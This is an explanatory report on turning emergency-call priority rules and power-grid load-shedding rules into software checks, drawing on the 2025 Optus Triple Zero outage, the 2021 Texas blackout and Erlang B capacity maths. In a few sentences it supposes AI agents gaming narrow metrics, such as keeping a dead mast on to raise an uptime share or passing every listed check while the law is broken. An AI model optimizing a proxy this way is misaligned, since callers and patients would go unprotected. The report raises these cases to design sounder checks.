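Waiting works well in this cell because it has room for many calls. In a rural cell with room for five, a call would end only every 24 seconds, and the tenth priority caller in line would wait four minutes. People may talk for longer in a disaster, which would lengthen every wait.

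The harder case is when a 911 call and a priority call are both waiting for the next free place. The FCC's policy section gives priority users access to radio channels "before any other users". Taken literally, that puts a county commissioner's call ahead of the spectator's 911 call. The ban on preempting 911 calls doesn't clearly apply, because a call that is still waiting can't be preempted. The FCC probably didn't intend this result, but a programmer turning the text into code would have to choose an order. In the table above, the operator puts 911 first.

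### When the caller's own network fails

If a phone's own network is unavailable, the phone can make an emergency call through any other network within range. This is called camp-on. The caller doesn't need a contract with the second network, but the phone has to detect that its own network has failed.

A mast that loses its link to the rest of the network can keep transmitting, so nearby phones stay on their usual network even though no call can get past the mast. Since November 2025, Australian operators have had to switch off a mast's connection to phones, which the rules call wilting, if it has lost all links to the core network and emergency calls can't get through. According to ACMA's *Access to the emergency call service during network outages*, a guide for phone companies, wilting forces emergency calls onto another network if one is available and in range. A mast may stay on if it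 can still send emergency calls through another operator's core network.

An agent that maximizes the share of masts in operation could easily leave a useless mast on when it should be switched off, because switching it off would lower that share.

The operator of the second network must carry calls that arrive this way, and all operators must take reasonable steps to test that camp-on works. Phone companies must also refuse service to phones that aren't set up to reach the emergency service both on their own network and, when that fails, on another. ACMA consulted on stronger rules for such phones in *Proposed updates to the Emergency Call Service Determination* (2026).

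These rules have two gaps. First, the duty to wilt applies only when a mast has lost all its links, so it doesn't cover a mast still connected to a core network where emergency calls fail. Second, operators in that situation must take reasonable steps not to obstruct camp-on only if the outage meets certain thresholds. A major outage must affect at least 100,000 services, or all of a company's services in a state, for more than an hour. Lower thresholds apply only in regional and remote areas. A two-hour fault that affects 50,000 services in Sydney would normally meet none of these thresholds, although the general duty to carry emergency calls would still apply.

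### How strong each promise is, and who can check it

Some of these promises are written as the strongest kind of guarantee, which holds in every admissible case. Others only require a company to make an effort, so they fit none of the four strengths of guarantee.

| Promise | Strength | What a machine could check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: each emergency call reaches the termination point | every admissible case | whether each call arrived | whether the cause of a failure was beyond the company's control |
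| Australia: 000 and 112 calls have the highest priority | every case, but only for the order of calls | whether any other type of call ranks above them | whether the order was enough to meet the carriage duty |
| Australia: networks keep working "as far as practicable" | duty of effort | whether a backup route exists and works | what was practicable |
| Australia: a cut-off mast stops serving phones | every admissible case | whether the mast has lost its links and is still transmitting | whether something beyond the company's control prevented the switch-off |
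| Australia: nothing obstructs camp-on in a large outage | duty of effort | whether test calls get through on another network | which steps were reasonable |
| EU: access to emergency services is uninterrupted | duty of effort | how long access was lost | which measures were necessary |
| US: a priority call never preempts a 911 call | every case, but only for this one cause of failure | the flags, and a log of calls that were cut off | whether the ban covers 911 calls that are still waiting |
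| US: 95% of priority calls connect | a probability per attempt, or only an average | the share of calls that connected | which calls and conditions should count |

The ban on preempting 911 calls is the easiest rule to build into an automated system because it is already a hard constraint, and software can test an agent's change against it before the change takes effect. But the ban only covers preemption, so a 911 call can still fail when a mast loses power or no capacity is free.

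Australia's carriage duty covers far more causes of failure, but it makes an exception for faults beyond the operator's control. An agent can't rely on that exception during an outage, because a court can take months to decide whether it applies. The operator therefore has to write a list in advance of the disturbances the agent must handle, such as the loss of any two masts or a tenfold rise in calls. If the list is too short, the agent can pass every check on it while the operator breaks the law.

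## Who is protected when a power grid must disconnect customers?

Australian phone companies must deliver every emergency call unless something beyond their control prevents it, but Texas utilities have no such duty to keep a hospital's power on. They keep registers of hospitals and of people who depend on medical equipment at home, but under state rules, being registered doesn't guarantee supply. Promises of supply elsewhere are also limited, partly because of how operators disconnect customers.

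### Why operators disconnect anyone

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators must produce what customers use at every moment. When a large generator fails, the others can't replace it instantly. For the first few seconds the missing energy comes from their spinning rotors, which slow down, and the frequency of the current falls with them. The normal frequency is 60 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second, in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. It begins to fall at this rate:

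df/dt = −f₀ × ΔP ÷ (2 × H × S)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the missing power and S the capacity of the generators still running. H is how many seconds the energy in their rotors could supply their full output. Suppose generators with a capacity of 50,000 megawatts (MW) are running, H is 4 seconds, and 2,500 MW is missing. The frequency then falls by 0.375 Hz per second and would reach 59.3 Hz in under two seconds if nothing else responded. Other generators and batteries respond, but if the frequency still falls too far, generators disconnect themselves to avoid damage, and the whole grid can lose power.

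Load shedding prevents this by reducing demand. MRO, a regional body that enforces grid standards, calls it a last resort and distinguishes two kinds in its article *Managing periods of bulk power system instability*.

Automatic shedding relies on relays, devices that measure frequency or voltage and open a switch at a preset value. Texas long used three frequency steps, disconnecting 5% of demand at 59.3 Hz, another 10% at 58.9 Hz and another 10% at 58.5 Hz. Nobody has time to choose customers at that moment, so engineers choose them in advance when they decide which feeders will have relays and at which step. An AI agent that moves feeders from one step to another during normal operation is therefore deciding who will lose power in a future emergency.

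In manual shedding, an operator orders utilities to disconnect a certain number of megawatts when supply is running short. The utilities' staff or software choose which feeders to disconnect. Utilities can usually rotate the outages so that no group of customers is off for long. MRO's *When manual load shedding is necessary* warns that an extreme event may require operators to shed a lot of demand quickly, and that some local problems keep one area off until conditions improve.

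### The feeder problem

A utility usually sheds demand by opening a switch at a substation, which disconnects everyone on the power line it controls. A patient on a ventilator may share that line with a shopping center, and the utility can't disconnect the shops at the substation without also disconnecting the patient. Many modern electricity meters contain a switch that could disconnect a single building, but sending commands to thousands of meters is slower and less certain than opening one switch.

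A large hospital may have its own feeder, which makes it easy to keep connected, but patients at home are spread across the grid. In the earlier example, one customer in 1,000 had life-support equipment. If such customers live at random locations and a feeder serves 2,000 customers, the chance that a feeder has none of them is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. A rule against disconnecting any of these patients would therefore prevent the operator from disconnecting about 86% of feeders.

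Sparing only the larger sites also has a cost. Consider a utility with 100 feeders that carry 10 MW each. Relays control 25 of them, and another 30 serve hospitals, fire stations or waterworks. That leaves 45 for manual shedding:

| Shortage | Feeders off at once | What customers on the 45 feeders experience |
|---|---|---|
| 150 MW | 15 | one hour off in every three |
| 300 MW | 30 | two hours off in every three |
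| 450 MW | 45 | no power until the shortage ends |
| 500 MW | 50 | no power, and five other feeders must also go off |

With a 500 MW shortage, the utility has to disconnect either critical sites or feeders it needs for automatic shedding. If it disconnects those feeders and another generator then fails, their relays will have nothing left to disconnect. In the Texas blackout of February 2021, the shortage was so large that many utilities could not rotate outages.

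### What EOP-011-4 requires

NERC's standard for grid emergencies, EOP-011-4, covers these choices. Part 1.2.5 lists what a transmission operator, the company that runs part of the high-voltage grid, must include in its plan for load shedding. NERC's *Extreme Cold Weather Preparedness* (2023), which explains the drafters' reasoning, sets out the clauses as they stood that February:

| Clause | What the plan must provide for | What it leaves open |
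|---|---|---|
| 1.2.5.1 | manual shedding fast enough for the emergency | how fast |
| 1.2.5.2 | minimizing the overlap between circuits for manual shedding and circuits that serve designated critical loads | which loads are critical, and how much overlap is acceptable |
| 1.2.5.3 | minimizing the overlap between circuits for manual shedding and circuits with relays | which overlap matters more when a utility can't avoid both |
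| 1.2.5.4 | shedding relay circuits manually only where conditions warrant it | which conditions |
| 1.2.5.5 | identifying and prioritizing critical natural gas facilities | how to identify and rank them |
| 1.2.5.6 | identifying the local utilities and line owners that must help | how to divide the work among them |

The final version moved the last clause into a separate requirement, under which transmission operators must identify and notify these companies every year.

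The words "minimize the overlap" describe an objective. Let xᵢ be 1 if feeder i is on the manual shedding list and 0 if it isn't. Let kᵢ be 1 if the feeder serves a critical load and 0 otherwise, let Lᵢ be its demand, and let D be the amount the utility must be able to shed. One way to turn the clause into a program is:

minimize k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ, subject to L₁x₁ + L₂x₂ + … + Lₙxₙ ≥ D

A ban on disconnecting critical feeders would be a hard constraint, kᵢxᵢ = 0 for every feeder. In the example above, a utility that also refused to disconnect its relay feeders could shed at most 450 MW under a ban. Under the objective it could shed 500 MW, and the best plan would disconnect five critical feeders.

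This program also counts every critical feeder equally. A feeder that serves a hospital adds one to the total, and so does one that serves a small pumping station. The drafters wrote that critical loads "should not all receive the same level of priority", but the standard doesn't rank hospitals, fire stations and waterworks. An agent using this program would need to get a ranking from another source.

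A federal inquiry into the 2021 blackout recommended protecting critical gas facilities from load shedding. The drafters replaced "protecting" with "prioritizing", although a ban on disconnection would be simpler to check. They considered a promise of protection unreasonable even for gas facilities, because operators may run out of other demand to shed and have to disconnect some critical sites to save the grid. They still expected most companies to exempt the few gas facilities that matter most to power stations. Other gas facilities could stay on the relay system but be set to disconnect at a lower frequency step, and therefore later.

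The standard excludes critical gas facilities from demand response, in which customers agree in advance to use less power when asked. For emergency load shedding, operators only have to identify and prioritize these facilities. Summaries can make the standard sound stronger. Camacho's *Extreme Weather Reliability and Compliance*, an article from the regional body that enforces NERC's standards in Texas, describes the aim as excluding critical gas facilities from both demand response and emergency load shedding in extreme cold.

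Gas facilities get this attention because many power stations burn gas. If a utility disconnects a 5 MW compressor on a gas pipeline, it may stop a 400 MW power station and make the shortage much worse. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-4 and TOP-002-5* (2024), from the US federal energy regulator, describes these gas facilities as "essential to the reliability of the bulk electric system". Hospitals are critical for a different reason. Disconnecting one doesn't endanger the grid, so a planner who ranks sites only by their value to the grid would put the compressor near the top of the list and the hospital near the bottom.

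The standard took effect in the United States on October 1, 2024, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter October 2024* (2024). When FERC approved the standard, it deferred a decision on NERC's proposal to allow another 30 months for the new provisions on relays and gas facilities. Ontario also applies NERC standards, and part 1.2.5 becomes binding there on April 1, 2027, according to *Ontario Enforcement Dates*, a schedule from IESO, the province's grid operator.

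### What a place on the register is worth

States and utilities define critical loads because the standard doesn't. In Texas, the definition in rule 25.52, reproduced in Justia's *Texas Administrative Code*, includes hospitals, police and fire stations, critical water and wastewater facilities, and customers with life-sustaining equipment at home. Under a second rule, 25.497, hospitals and police stations can register as critical for public safety. A household can register as "critical care" if someone there needs an electrical device to stay alive, or as "chronic condition" if the medical need is serious but less immediate.

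Under the 2018 version of rule 25.497, in the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Substantive Rules Applicable to Electric Service Providers* (2018), designating a household, public safety site or industrial site as critical "does not guarantee the uninterrupted supply of electricity". Rule 25.52 has a similar sentence for gas facilities. The designation offers none of the four strengths of guarantee used to assess phone networks, because it doesn't set even a probability or an average.

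Registration still has some value. The utility Entergy Texas uses its register to prioritize service during controlled outages and when it restores power, according to *Critical Service customers*, its page for hospitals and similar sites. Registered households get some protection against disconnection over unpaid bills, which is separate from load shedding. The utility Oncor tells customers who can't do without electricity to make other arrangements.

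Under the EU's 2017 network code on electricity emergencies, special conditions apply when operators disconnect or reconnect "high-priority significant grid users." The code doesn't name hospitals. Unless national law already sets the list of these users and the conditions, transmission operators draw up both for national regulators to approve. "Significant grid users" are mostly power stations and large sites connected directly to the transmission grid, so patients at home can't qualify, and any protection for them has to come from national rules.

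Under Britain's Electricity Supply Emergency Code, the government can order planned disconnections in rotation, usually for three hours at a time. Certain important sites, including major hospitals, can apply to be "protected sites" and stay connected. A site generally needs its own feeder (the line that supplies it) to qualify, because otherwise the utility would have to keep everyone else on the line connected too. Households with medical equipment don't qualify, but they can join a separate register that entitles them to advance warning and other help.

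A patient who relies on medical equipment at home may benefit more from a limit on the length of each outage than from a place on a list. Suppose a ventilator has a four-hour battery that recharges fully in two hours. The patient can get through an outage of one hour in every three for as long as the rotation continues, even if the feeder has no priority. If the shortage grows to 450 MW and the rotation stops with the feeder off, the battery runs out after four hours. If a utility recorded each registered patient's battery life, it could give an agent a precise rule, such as never leaving that feeder off for more than three hours at a time. Neither the EOP-011-4 clauses nor the Texas register requires this.

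### Naming who can be cut

Texas has also tried the opposite approach, which is to specify customers that utilities must be able to disconnect. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), known as Senate Bill 6, is aimed mainly at data centers. It has four separate provisions for reducing their demand, and ERCOT, the company that runs most of the Texas grid, has a part in each:

| Section | Which customers | When they reduce demand | Payment |
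|---|---|---|---|
| 39.170(a) | those connected at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025 | during firm load shedding | none mentioned |
| 37.0561(e) | new or expanded sites above 75 MW with backup generators for at least half their demand | when ERCOT orders it, after using the other services it can buy | none mentioned |
| 39.170(b) | sites of at least 75 MW that volunteer | before an expected emergency, with 24 hours' notice | yes, set by competition |
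| 39.169 | new large sites that share a connection with an existing generator | in events that the state commission specifies | none, under the commission's rules |

Firm load shedding means disconnecting customers whom utilities are normally obliged to supply. Section 39.170(a) requires each utility to have a procedure for firm load shedding, and any necessary equipment, in place before it connects a new customer. The section exempts critical gas facilities and critical industrial customers, broadly those where a power cut would endanger life on site. It has no 75 MW threshold, although descriptions of the law often include one.

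The law requires data centers and other large non-critical users to accept curtailment during firm load shedding, as Utility Dive reported when the governor signed it, but it doesn't require utilities to cut them first. According to an analysis of the bill for the Texas Legislature, large customers must "share the load shed obligation". A utility could comply by including a data center in the same rotation as everyone else. Section 37.0561(e) comes closer to putting data centers first, because ERCOT may use it before ordinary customers lose power, but ERCOT isn't required to.

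The approach has a practical advantage over registers. A customer connected at transmission voltage doesn't share a neighborhood feeder, so a utility can disconnect it without cutting off a patient next door. Disconnecting one 260 MW data center reduces demand as much as disconnecting 26 of the 10 MW feeders in the example, which would cut off 52,000 customers, about 52 of them with life-support equipment.

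Protecting essential services also requires knowing what each customer does. A data center might hold a hospital's records or run the software that routes emergency calls. Backup generators may keep it working, but section 39.170(a) applies whether or not the data center has them. A utility that treats all data centers as expendable could therefore keep a hospital's power on but cut off access to its records.

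### The Goodnight Wind case

The first major dispute under the law arose from section 39.169, which covers sites that share a connection with a generator. In July 2026 the state's Public Utility Commission decided Docket 59220, on whether a proposed 260 MW AI data center beside the 265.5 MW Goodnight wind farm in the Texas Panhandle had to shut down within 30 minutes in an emergency. The commission had already required this of another data center of about the same size at the site.

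The developers objected that ERCOT was counting the same wind farm twice. The two data centers together would have to give up 525.5 MW, although the wind farm could supply only about half of that. According to *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, an account of the case by the law firm White & Case, the developers argued that the section lets the commission make up only for the generation a project takes off the grid. ERCOT replied that companies could then pair huge data centers with tiny generators, and it would be unable to curtail most of the demand.

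The commission sided with ERCOT. If only the first data center shut down, the second would use the wind farm's power, and none of it would reach the grid. That reasoning is sound on a windy day. On a still day, the wind farm produces little power, but shutting down both data centers still helps other customers because it frees whatever power the two were drawing from the grid.

The developers also warned that a 30-minute shutdown could damage servers and lose data. The commission treated this as a commercial risk the developers had accepted in return for a faster connection, but agreed that ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable". Construction Dive reports that the site's operator must disconnect it with a physical breaker if necessary and can't take part in paid demand response. The developers argued that excluding the site from demand response deprives ERCOT of demand it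 could otherwise control. That objection is fair on ordinary days, but in an emergency ERCOT can order the shutdown anyway.

In one condition that directly affects nearby households, the commission excluded the data center from the calculation of the two cooperatives' shares of load-shedding orders. ERCOT divides these orders among utilities roughly according to their demand. Suppose a cooperative's other customers use 240 MW and ERCOT orders a 10% cut. If the 260 MW data center counted toward the cooperative's demand, the cooperative would have to cut 50 MW. If the data center were already off and the cooperative got no credit for that, its other customers would bear the whole cut and lose 21% of their supply. With the data center excluded, they would lose 24 MW, or 10%.

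*Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the Texas utility commission adopted standards in September for connecting large customers, after dropping a proposed non-refundable fee and extending deadlines. Those two changes affect the cost of connecting and developers' deadlines, but not which customers utilities disconnect first.

The 30-minute requirement also helps only when ERCOT foresees a shortage. If a large generator fails without warning and the frequency drops to 59.3 Hz within seconds, the relays will disconnect their feeders, including any that supply a ventilator, long before the data center has to respond.

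## How have emergency and essential services failed despite the rules?

In September 2025, an upgrade at the Australian phone company Optus blocked most emergency calls across a large part of the country for almost 14 hours, even though the law already required phone companies to deliver them. Texas utilities already had lists of critical sites in February 2021, when they cut power to customers to save the grid, and the cuts included gas facilities that supplied power stations. People, not AI agents, made the decisions behind both failures, often by following approved plans. An agent working from the same plans and data could have made the same decisions.

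### How a firewall upgrade blocked emergency calls

Optus had asked its contractor Nokia to upgrade 18 firewalls, devices that filter network traffic. The first 15 went well, according to Surfing Complexity. The sixteenth, at an exchange in South Australia, caused the outage. Optus's board later commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, a former director of the broadband company NBN. TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, has a detailed account of the findings.

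In six earlier upgrades of this type of firewall, engineers had left it connected. This time an Optus engineer decided to isolate it "to err on the side of caution". Isolating a firewall is safe only if engineers first reroute its traffic, and Optus's instructions to Nokia did not clearly include that step. Nokia then chose a 2022 procedure that omitted it, although a newer procedure had been used at the same exchange weeks earlier. Three reviewers missed the omission. Nokia rated the work as urgent but with "no impact", which let the work bypass a deeper engineering review.

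Shortly after midnight on September 18, Nokia locked the gateway through which the calls passed. Ordinary calls failed briefly, and then phones registered with a backup gateway and carried on. An emergency call needs a fresh registration each time. When the main gateway didn't accept it, the phone had to choose between another gateway, another company's network and another type of radio signal. Most calls never got through:

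| What happened to the call | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| connected by another path within Optus | 84 | 14% |
| connected through Telstra or TPG, the other two mobile operators | 66 | 11% |
| did not connect | 455 | 75% |

Some accounts wrongly say that all 605 calls failed. Early reports linked four deaths to the outage, but police later told Optus that only two were linked, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. Coroners were still investigating in September 2026.

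The gateway stayed locked for so long partly because Nokia had split the job over two nights, locking the gateway on the first and planning to upgrade the firewall on the second. If it had done both in one session, the gateway would have been locked for about six hours.

### Why nobody acted for 13 hours

The national total that Optus used to monitor emergency calls showed nothing clearly wrong. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. The 605 calls come to about 43 an hour, of which about 11 connected, a shortfall of 32. Suppose the national total is normally 400 connected emergency calls an hour. If calls arrive independently, that total typically varies by about 20 (the square root of 400), so a fall of 32 could pass for a quiet hour. A monitor for the affected area alone would have shown a fall from about 43 calls to 11. A count of 43 typically varies by less than seven, so this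 fall would have been almost five times the normal variation.

There were other warnings. The first alert came minutes after the work began, and Nokia attributed it to the planned change. After a second alert half an hour later, Optus asked whether the firewall work had caused it, but nobody investigated. Checks after the work showed that call failures were rising, and the engineers missed this too.

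Customers noticed the fault before Optus did. From 10:13 a.m., five people told the company they couldn't reach the emergency number. The call-center script focused on whether the caller was in immediate danger, so staff didn't escalate any of the reports. Optus tested emergency calls only after the South Australian ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 p.m. At 2:20 p.m., it told Nokia to unlock the gateway, and calls began to connect within minutes.

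Even then, Optus didn't know how many calls had failed. It told the federal communications department at 2:52 p.m. that the fault had affected up to ten calls, according to Chisholm's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*. An agent given that figure as the cost c would have underestimated the harm by a factor of about 45.

### Why many phones didn't switch networks

Camp-on should have moved the failed calls to other networks. But Optus's masts were still working and ordinary calls still connected, so nothing forced phones off the network. Each phone had to detect on its own that emergency calls were failing.

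A timer in the Optus network, which set how long an emergency call kept trying to connect, probably made this harder. Optus had cut it from 600 seconds to 10 because some Google Pixel 6A phones couldn't reach the emergency number after a failed call, and a shorter timer let them retry sooner. A newer version of Android fixed those phones, but Optus kept the short timer. Other Australian operators used 150 to 600 seconds. The Schott review found no other significant difference in how the networks handled emergency calls. Optus has since gone back to 600 seconds.

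In laboratory tests of the 10-second setting, an Apple phone usually tried a second address and often connected if the network rejected the call within 10 seconds. If the network didn't respond, the phone began looking for a 3G signal, but Australian operators had shut down their 3G networks. Some phones then found another operator after 40 to 60 seconds, while others never did. Samsung phones often tried several routes at once, and even their successful calls frequently took 40 to 60 seconds.

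The caller hears only silence during that time. iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* reports that Schott thought people in an emergency were unlikely to wait so long. Some calls may therefore have failed because the caller hung up before the phone found another network. This can't explain every failure, since some phones never connected in the laboratory either. During the outage, some phones connected while others of the same model did not. The review called for an urgent industry-wide investigation.

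### What the review blamed

Schott counted at least ten mistakes and blamed them on a lack of care and discipline. The review also criticized Optus's weak risk management and its crisis manual, which at more than 40 pages was too long for anyone to read in a crisis. Optus accepted all 21 of the review's recommendations, including holding regular incident exercises and telling customers that an emergency call may take up to a minute to connect.

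The blog Surfing Complexity objects that carelessness explains very little. The engineer who locked the gateway carried out a procedure that colleagues had chosen and reviewed, and the decision to isolate the firewall was a precaution. The review doesn't establish why Nokia chose the 2022 procedure. The blog goes too far in saying that none of the ten mistakes involved ignoring a process, because some engineers skipped meetings held to assess the impact of the work. But the step that cut off the calls did follow an approved procedure, so an AI agent that followed approved procedures perfectly would have locked the gateway too.

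### The court case and the outages of 2026

In July 2026 the regulator, ACMA, took Optus Mobile to the Federal Court. It alleges that on 1,005 occasions the company failed both to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to the termination point. ACMA didn't explain in its announcement why this figure is higher than the 605 calls in the review. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per contravention, or about A$251 million for 1,005 contraventions. Press reports put the maximum at A$500 million, which would fit if the court counted each occasion as two contraventions, one for each duty. Companies in the Optus group had already paid more than A$12 million in penalties over emergency calls, including calls that failed in a November 2023 outage.

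Another Optus outage disrupted calls in three states and the Northern Territory for about 76 minutes on September 11, 2026, and 46 emergency calls failed, according to Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026). Police checked on the callers and found that none needed further help. Optus says its monitoring found the fault within minutes, compared with 13 hours in the earlier outage. But this fault also stopped ordinary calls for about 190,000 customers, which made it much easier to detect. The quick response doesn't show that Optus would now notice a fault affecting only emergency calls.

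Other operators have also failed. *Senate report demands Triple Zero overhaul* (Crosby, 2026) lists a nationwide Vodafone outage in June 2026 and a Telstra outage in July in which more than 600 emergency calls failed. A Senate inquiry that examined eight failures since 2018 published 11 recommendations in September. According to The Point, a news site run by an Australian think tank, the most prominent is that the government consider setting up a public authority to answer emergency calls in place of Telstra.

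A public answering service would not have prevented the 2025 outage, because the calls failed before they reached Telstra. The inquiry's recommendation for reliability standards with substantial civil penalties is more relevant. Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra’s hands* (2026) reports that these standards would cover the phone companies' own networks. The inquiry also recommended letting customers roam onto other networks for ordinary calls and texts, although Labor senators opposed this and Coalition senators wanted to wait for a separate inquiry. Roaming could help people whose own operator has no coverage, but emergency callers could already use any network in 2025, and most of their phones failed to switch.

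### How Texas cut power to its own fuel supply

In the Texas blackout, the network map was missing a whole category of essential sites. According to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the report of a joint federal inquiry, power stations were failing in extreme cold shortly after midnight on February 15, while demand for heating was close to a record. ERCOT ordered utilities to cut 1,000 MW of demand at 1:20 a.m. and soon ordered more cuts. The grid's frequency still fell so low that about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected automatically after nine minutes, which could have blacked out the whole grid. The frequency recovered after more than four minutes.

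By that evening, utilities were cutting off 20,000 MW of demand, and the cuts lasted nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died during the cold spell, most from causes connected to the power cuts, such as hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions worsened by the cold. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

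Much of the equipment that produces and processes fuel for gas-fired power stations runs on electricity. Utilities had planned their load shedding to spare critical sites, but most of the gas facilities the inquiry surveyed were not listed as critical or protected in any other way. This may have been partly because a state application form excluded "field services", which could have discouraged gas producers from applying, even if their equipment was important. ERCOT did not foresee the danger either, because it decides how much load to shed while the utilities decide where.

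Load shedding of this kind can defeat itself. Let S be the demand that utilities disconnect, g the share of it that powers gas equipment, and m the generation that stops for each megawatt of gas equipment that loses power. Then:

net relief = S − g × m × S = S × (1 − g × m)

In the earlier example, a 5 MW compressor kept a 400 MW power station running, so m is 80. If a utility sheds 1,000 MW of demand and 12.5 MW of that powers such compressors, it also loses 1,000 MW of generation, and the shortage stays the same. If compressors make up more than 1.25% of the demand it sheds, the shortage grows as it sheds more.

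The loss is also delayed, because pipelines and storage still hold some gas. An operator who sheds the 1,000 MW sees the frequency rise at once, but the power station may not stop until hours later. An agent scored on the next ten minutes would learn that disconnecting the compressor had worked.

### How much the lost power mattered

The real effect in Texas was smaller than this example might suggest, though its exact size is unknown. Freezing and other direct effects of the weather caused 58% of the fall in gas production across the affected region, which also included parts of neighboring states. Loss of power caused 23.5% (21.5% in another passage of the inquiry's report). That figure includes both load shedding and power lines that the storm brought down. The inquiry couldn't separate the two because they happened at the same time and utilities had no record of which gas sites were critical.

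Load shedding did not start the fuel shortage, since 60% of the gas-fired generating units that had trouble getting fuel had failed or reduced output before utilities shed any load. At gas processing plants, power cuts accounted for 15% of the decline on February 14, before the shedding, and 21% on February 17, when the losses were greatest. Storm damage may explain some of that increase, but it is consistent with the inquiry's view that shedding contributed to the decline in gas supply.

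A correct register would have made the blackout less severe but would not have prevented it. Frozen equipment at power stations caused 44.2% of generator failures in the region, while gas supply problems caused 27.3%.

It would also have left utilities with less to disconnect. At the worst point, ERCOT ordered them to shed 28% of demand manually. Another 25% was reserved for automatic relays, which left 47% for everything else, including the hospitals and police stations already protected. Some utilities had to manually disconnect circuits reserved for the relays.

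In June 2021, Texas passed Senate Bill 3, which requires officials to map the electricity supply chain every year and identify its critical sites. Gas facilities can be designated as critical only if they are prepared to operate in a weather emergency.

### What an automated guarantee must include

Both cases have consequences for anyone who turns a priority rule into software. Measuring emergency calls separately from ordinary ones is necessary but not enough, because Optus already did so. The operator also needs figures for areas small enough for a local fault to stand out. One way to write this is:

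for every area r and every time window t: connected emergency calls ÷ attempted emergency calls ≥ 1 − δ

Attempted calls are hard to count, because a call that never reaches the network's records looks the same as a call nobody made. Test calls help. If an operator makes one every five minutes in each area and 75% of calls there fail, the chance that three in a row succeed is 0.25³, or under 2%, so the fault would almost certainly show within 15 minutes. This assumes that test calls fail as often as real ones, so the operator should use several phone models. Test calls must also end before they take up a call-taker's time.

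Software that watches these figures can miss a failure, as the dashboard did when the five Optus customers correctly reported one. A report that someone can't reach the emergency number should therefore trigger a test call in the caller's area.

The guarantee must also cover the whole path. Reserved radio channels were useless in South Australia while the gateway behind them was locked. For a hospital's power supply, the path includes the power station, its gas pipeline and the feeder that powers the pipeline's compressor. Before an agent disables equipment, a check should confirm that every protected service still has a working route without it. A general network map isn't enough, because ordinary calls had another route around the locked gateway and a check based on them would have approved the change.

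Such a check relies on a register of what is protected, and both registers were wrong. Texas utilities' lists omitted most gas facilities, and Optus's equipment database listed the firewall as "low risk". A hard constraint that forbids an agent to disconnect critical sites would have relied on the same lists and allowed both mistakes. Treating an unclassified site as unknown is safer than treating it as expendable. Two grid companies in a neighboring region did roughly this during the 2021 storm. They contacted gas companies and either left their sites connected or confirmed that the sites had their own generators before disconnecting them. But an agent that treated every unclassified site as critical would soon run out of feeders to disconnect, so someone has to complete the register before the emergency.

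Operators also have to test backups under the conditions they will be needed in. In Texas and neighboring states, 81% of the generator failures caused by freezing happened at temperatures the units were supposedly designed to withstand. An agent that planned with those ratings would have counted on power that didn't exist. Senate Bill 3 now provides for at least one load-shedding drill each summer and each winter. These drills can show whether a utility can rotate outages, but not whether a frozen power station will start.

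To test phones usefully, an operator would lock a gateway on purpose in a laboratory copy of the network, try each common phone model, and record how many seconds it takes to connect. A call that connects after the caller has hung up should count as a failure. The operator should repeat the test after changing any relevant setting, because the 10-second timer was meant to help emergency callers but probably cut many of them off. Testing whether phones can switch networks won't help in the many rural places that only one operator covers, where the guarantee depends entirely on that operator's own backup route.

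## How much capacity must be kept free for emergency calls?

A phone network can protect emergency calls by refusing ordinary calls before it is full, a method called reservation. Telephone engineers worked out how to calculate the amount of capacity to reserve long before AI agents existed. The same mathematics gives the number of ordinary calls the network must refuse as a result.

### Offered load and the Erlang B formula

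In this example, ordinary and emergency calls use the same 10 lines. A line is whatever one call occupies, such as a circuit between two exchanges or a share of a cell's radio capacity. Each hour, people make 240 ordinary calls and 15 emergency calls at random times. Both kinds last two minutes on average.

Engineers measure demand by its offered load, the average number of calls that would be in progress if the network never refused one. The unit is the erlang. Here the ordinary calls amount to 480 minutes of conversation every 60 minutes, or 8 erlangs, and the emergency calls add 0.5.

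Ten lines can carry an average of 8.5 calls at once, but random calls bunch together, so all ten lines are sometimes busy. In 1917, A. K. Erlang published a formula for how often this happens, and Zukerman (2013) derives it in *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models*. Let λ be the number of calls per minute, 1/μ their average length in minutes, and A = λ/μ the offered load. Let pₙ be the share of time that exactly n of the C lines are busy.

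The number of busy lines goes up by one when a call starts and down by one when a call ends, which mathematicians call a birth-death chain. Over a long period, it must rise from n − 1 to n as often as it falls back. Calls arrive at rate λ, and each of the n calls in progress ends at rate μ, so:

λ × pₙ₋₁ = n × μ × pₙ, which gives pₙ = pₙ₋₁ × A ÷ n

Applying this repeatedly gives pₙ = p₀ × Aⁿ ÷ n!, and the shares must add up to one. Because calls arrive at random, the share of calls that find every line busy equals the share of time that every line is busy. This is the Erlang B formula:

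E_C(A) = (A^C ÷ C!) ÷ (1 + A + A² ÷ 2! + … + A^C ÷ C!)

With 10 lines and 8.5 erlangs of traffic, the network refuses 14.5% of calls. Without any priority rule, it refuses emergency calls at the same rate, which amounts to about two every hour.

### What two reserved lines do

Now suppose the network reserves g lines, so that it refuses an ordinary call once all but g lines are busy. Engineers call this trunk reservation on links between exchanges and guard channels in mobile cells. Above C − g busy lines, only an emergency call can push the number up, so the emergency load a replaces the total load A:

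pₙ = pₙ₋₁ × A ÷ n for n up to C − g

pₙ = pₙ₋₁ × a ÷ n for n above C − g

The network refuses an emergency call only when all C lines are busy, so the refusal rate for emergency calls is p_C. The refusal rate for ordinary calls is the sum of the shares from p_{C−g} to p_C.

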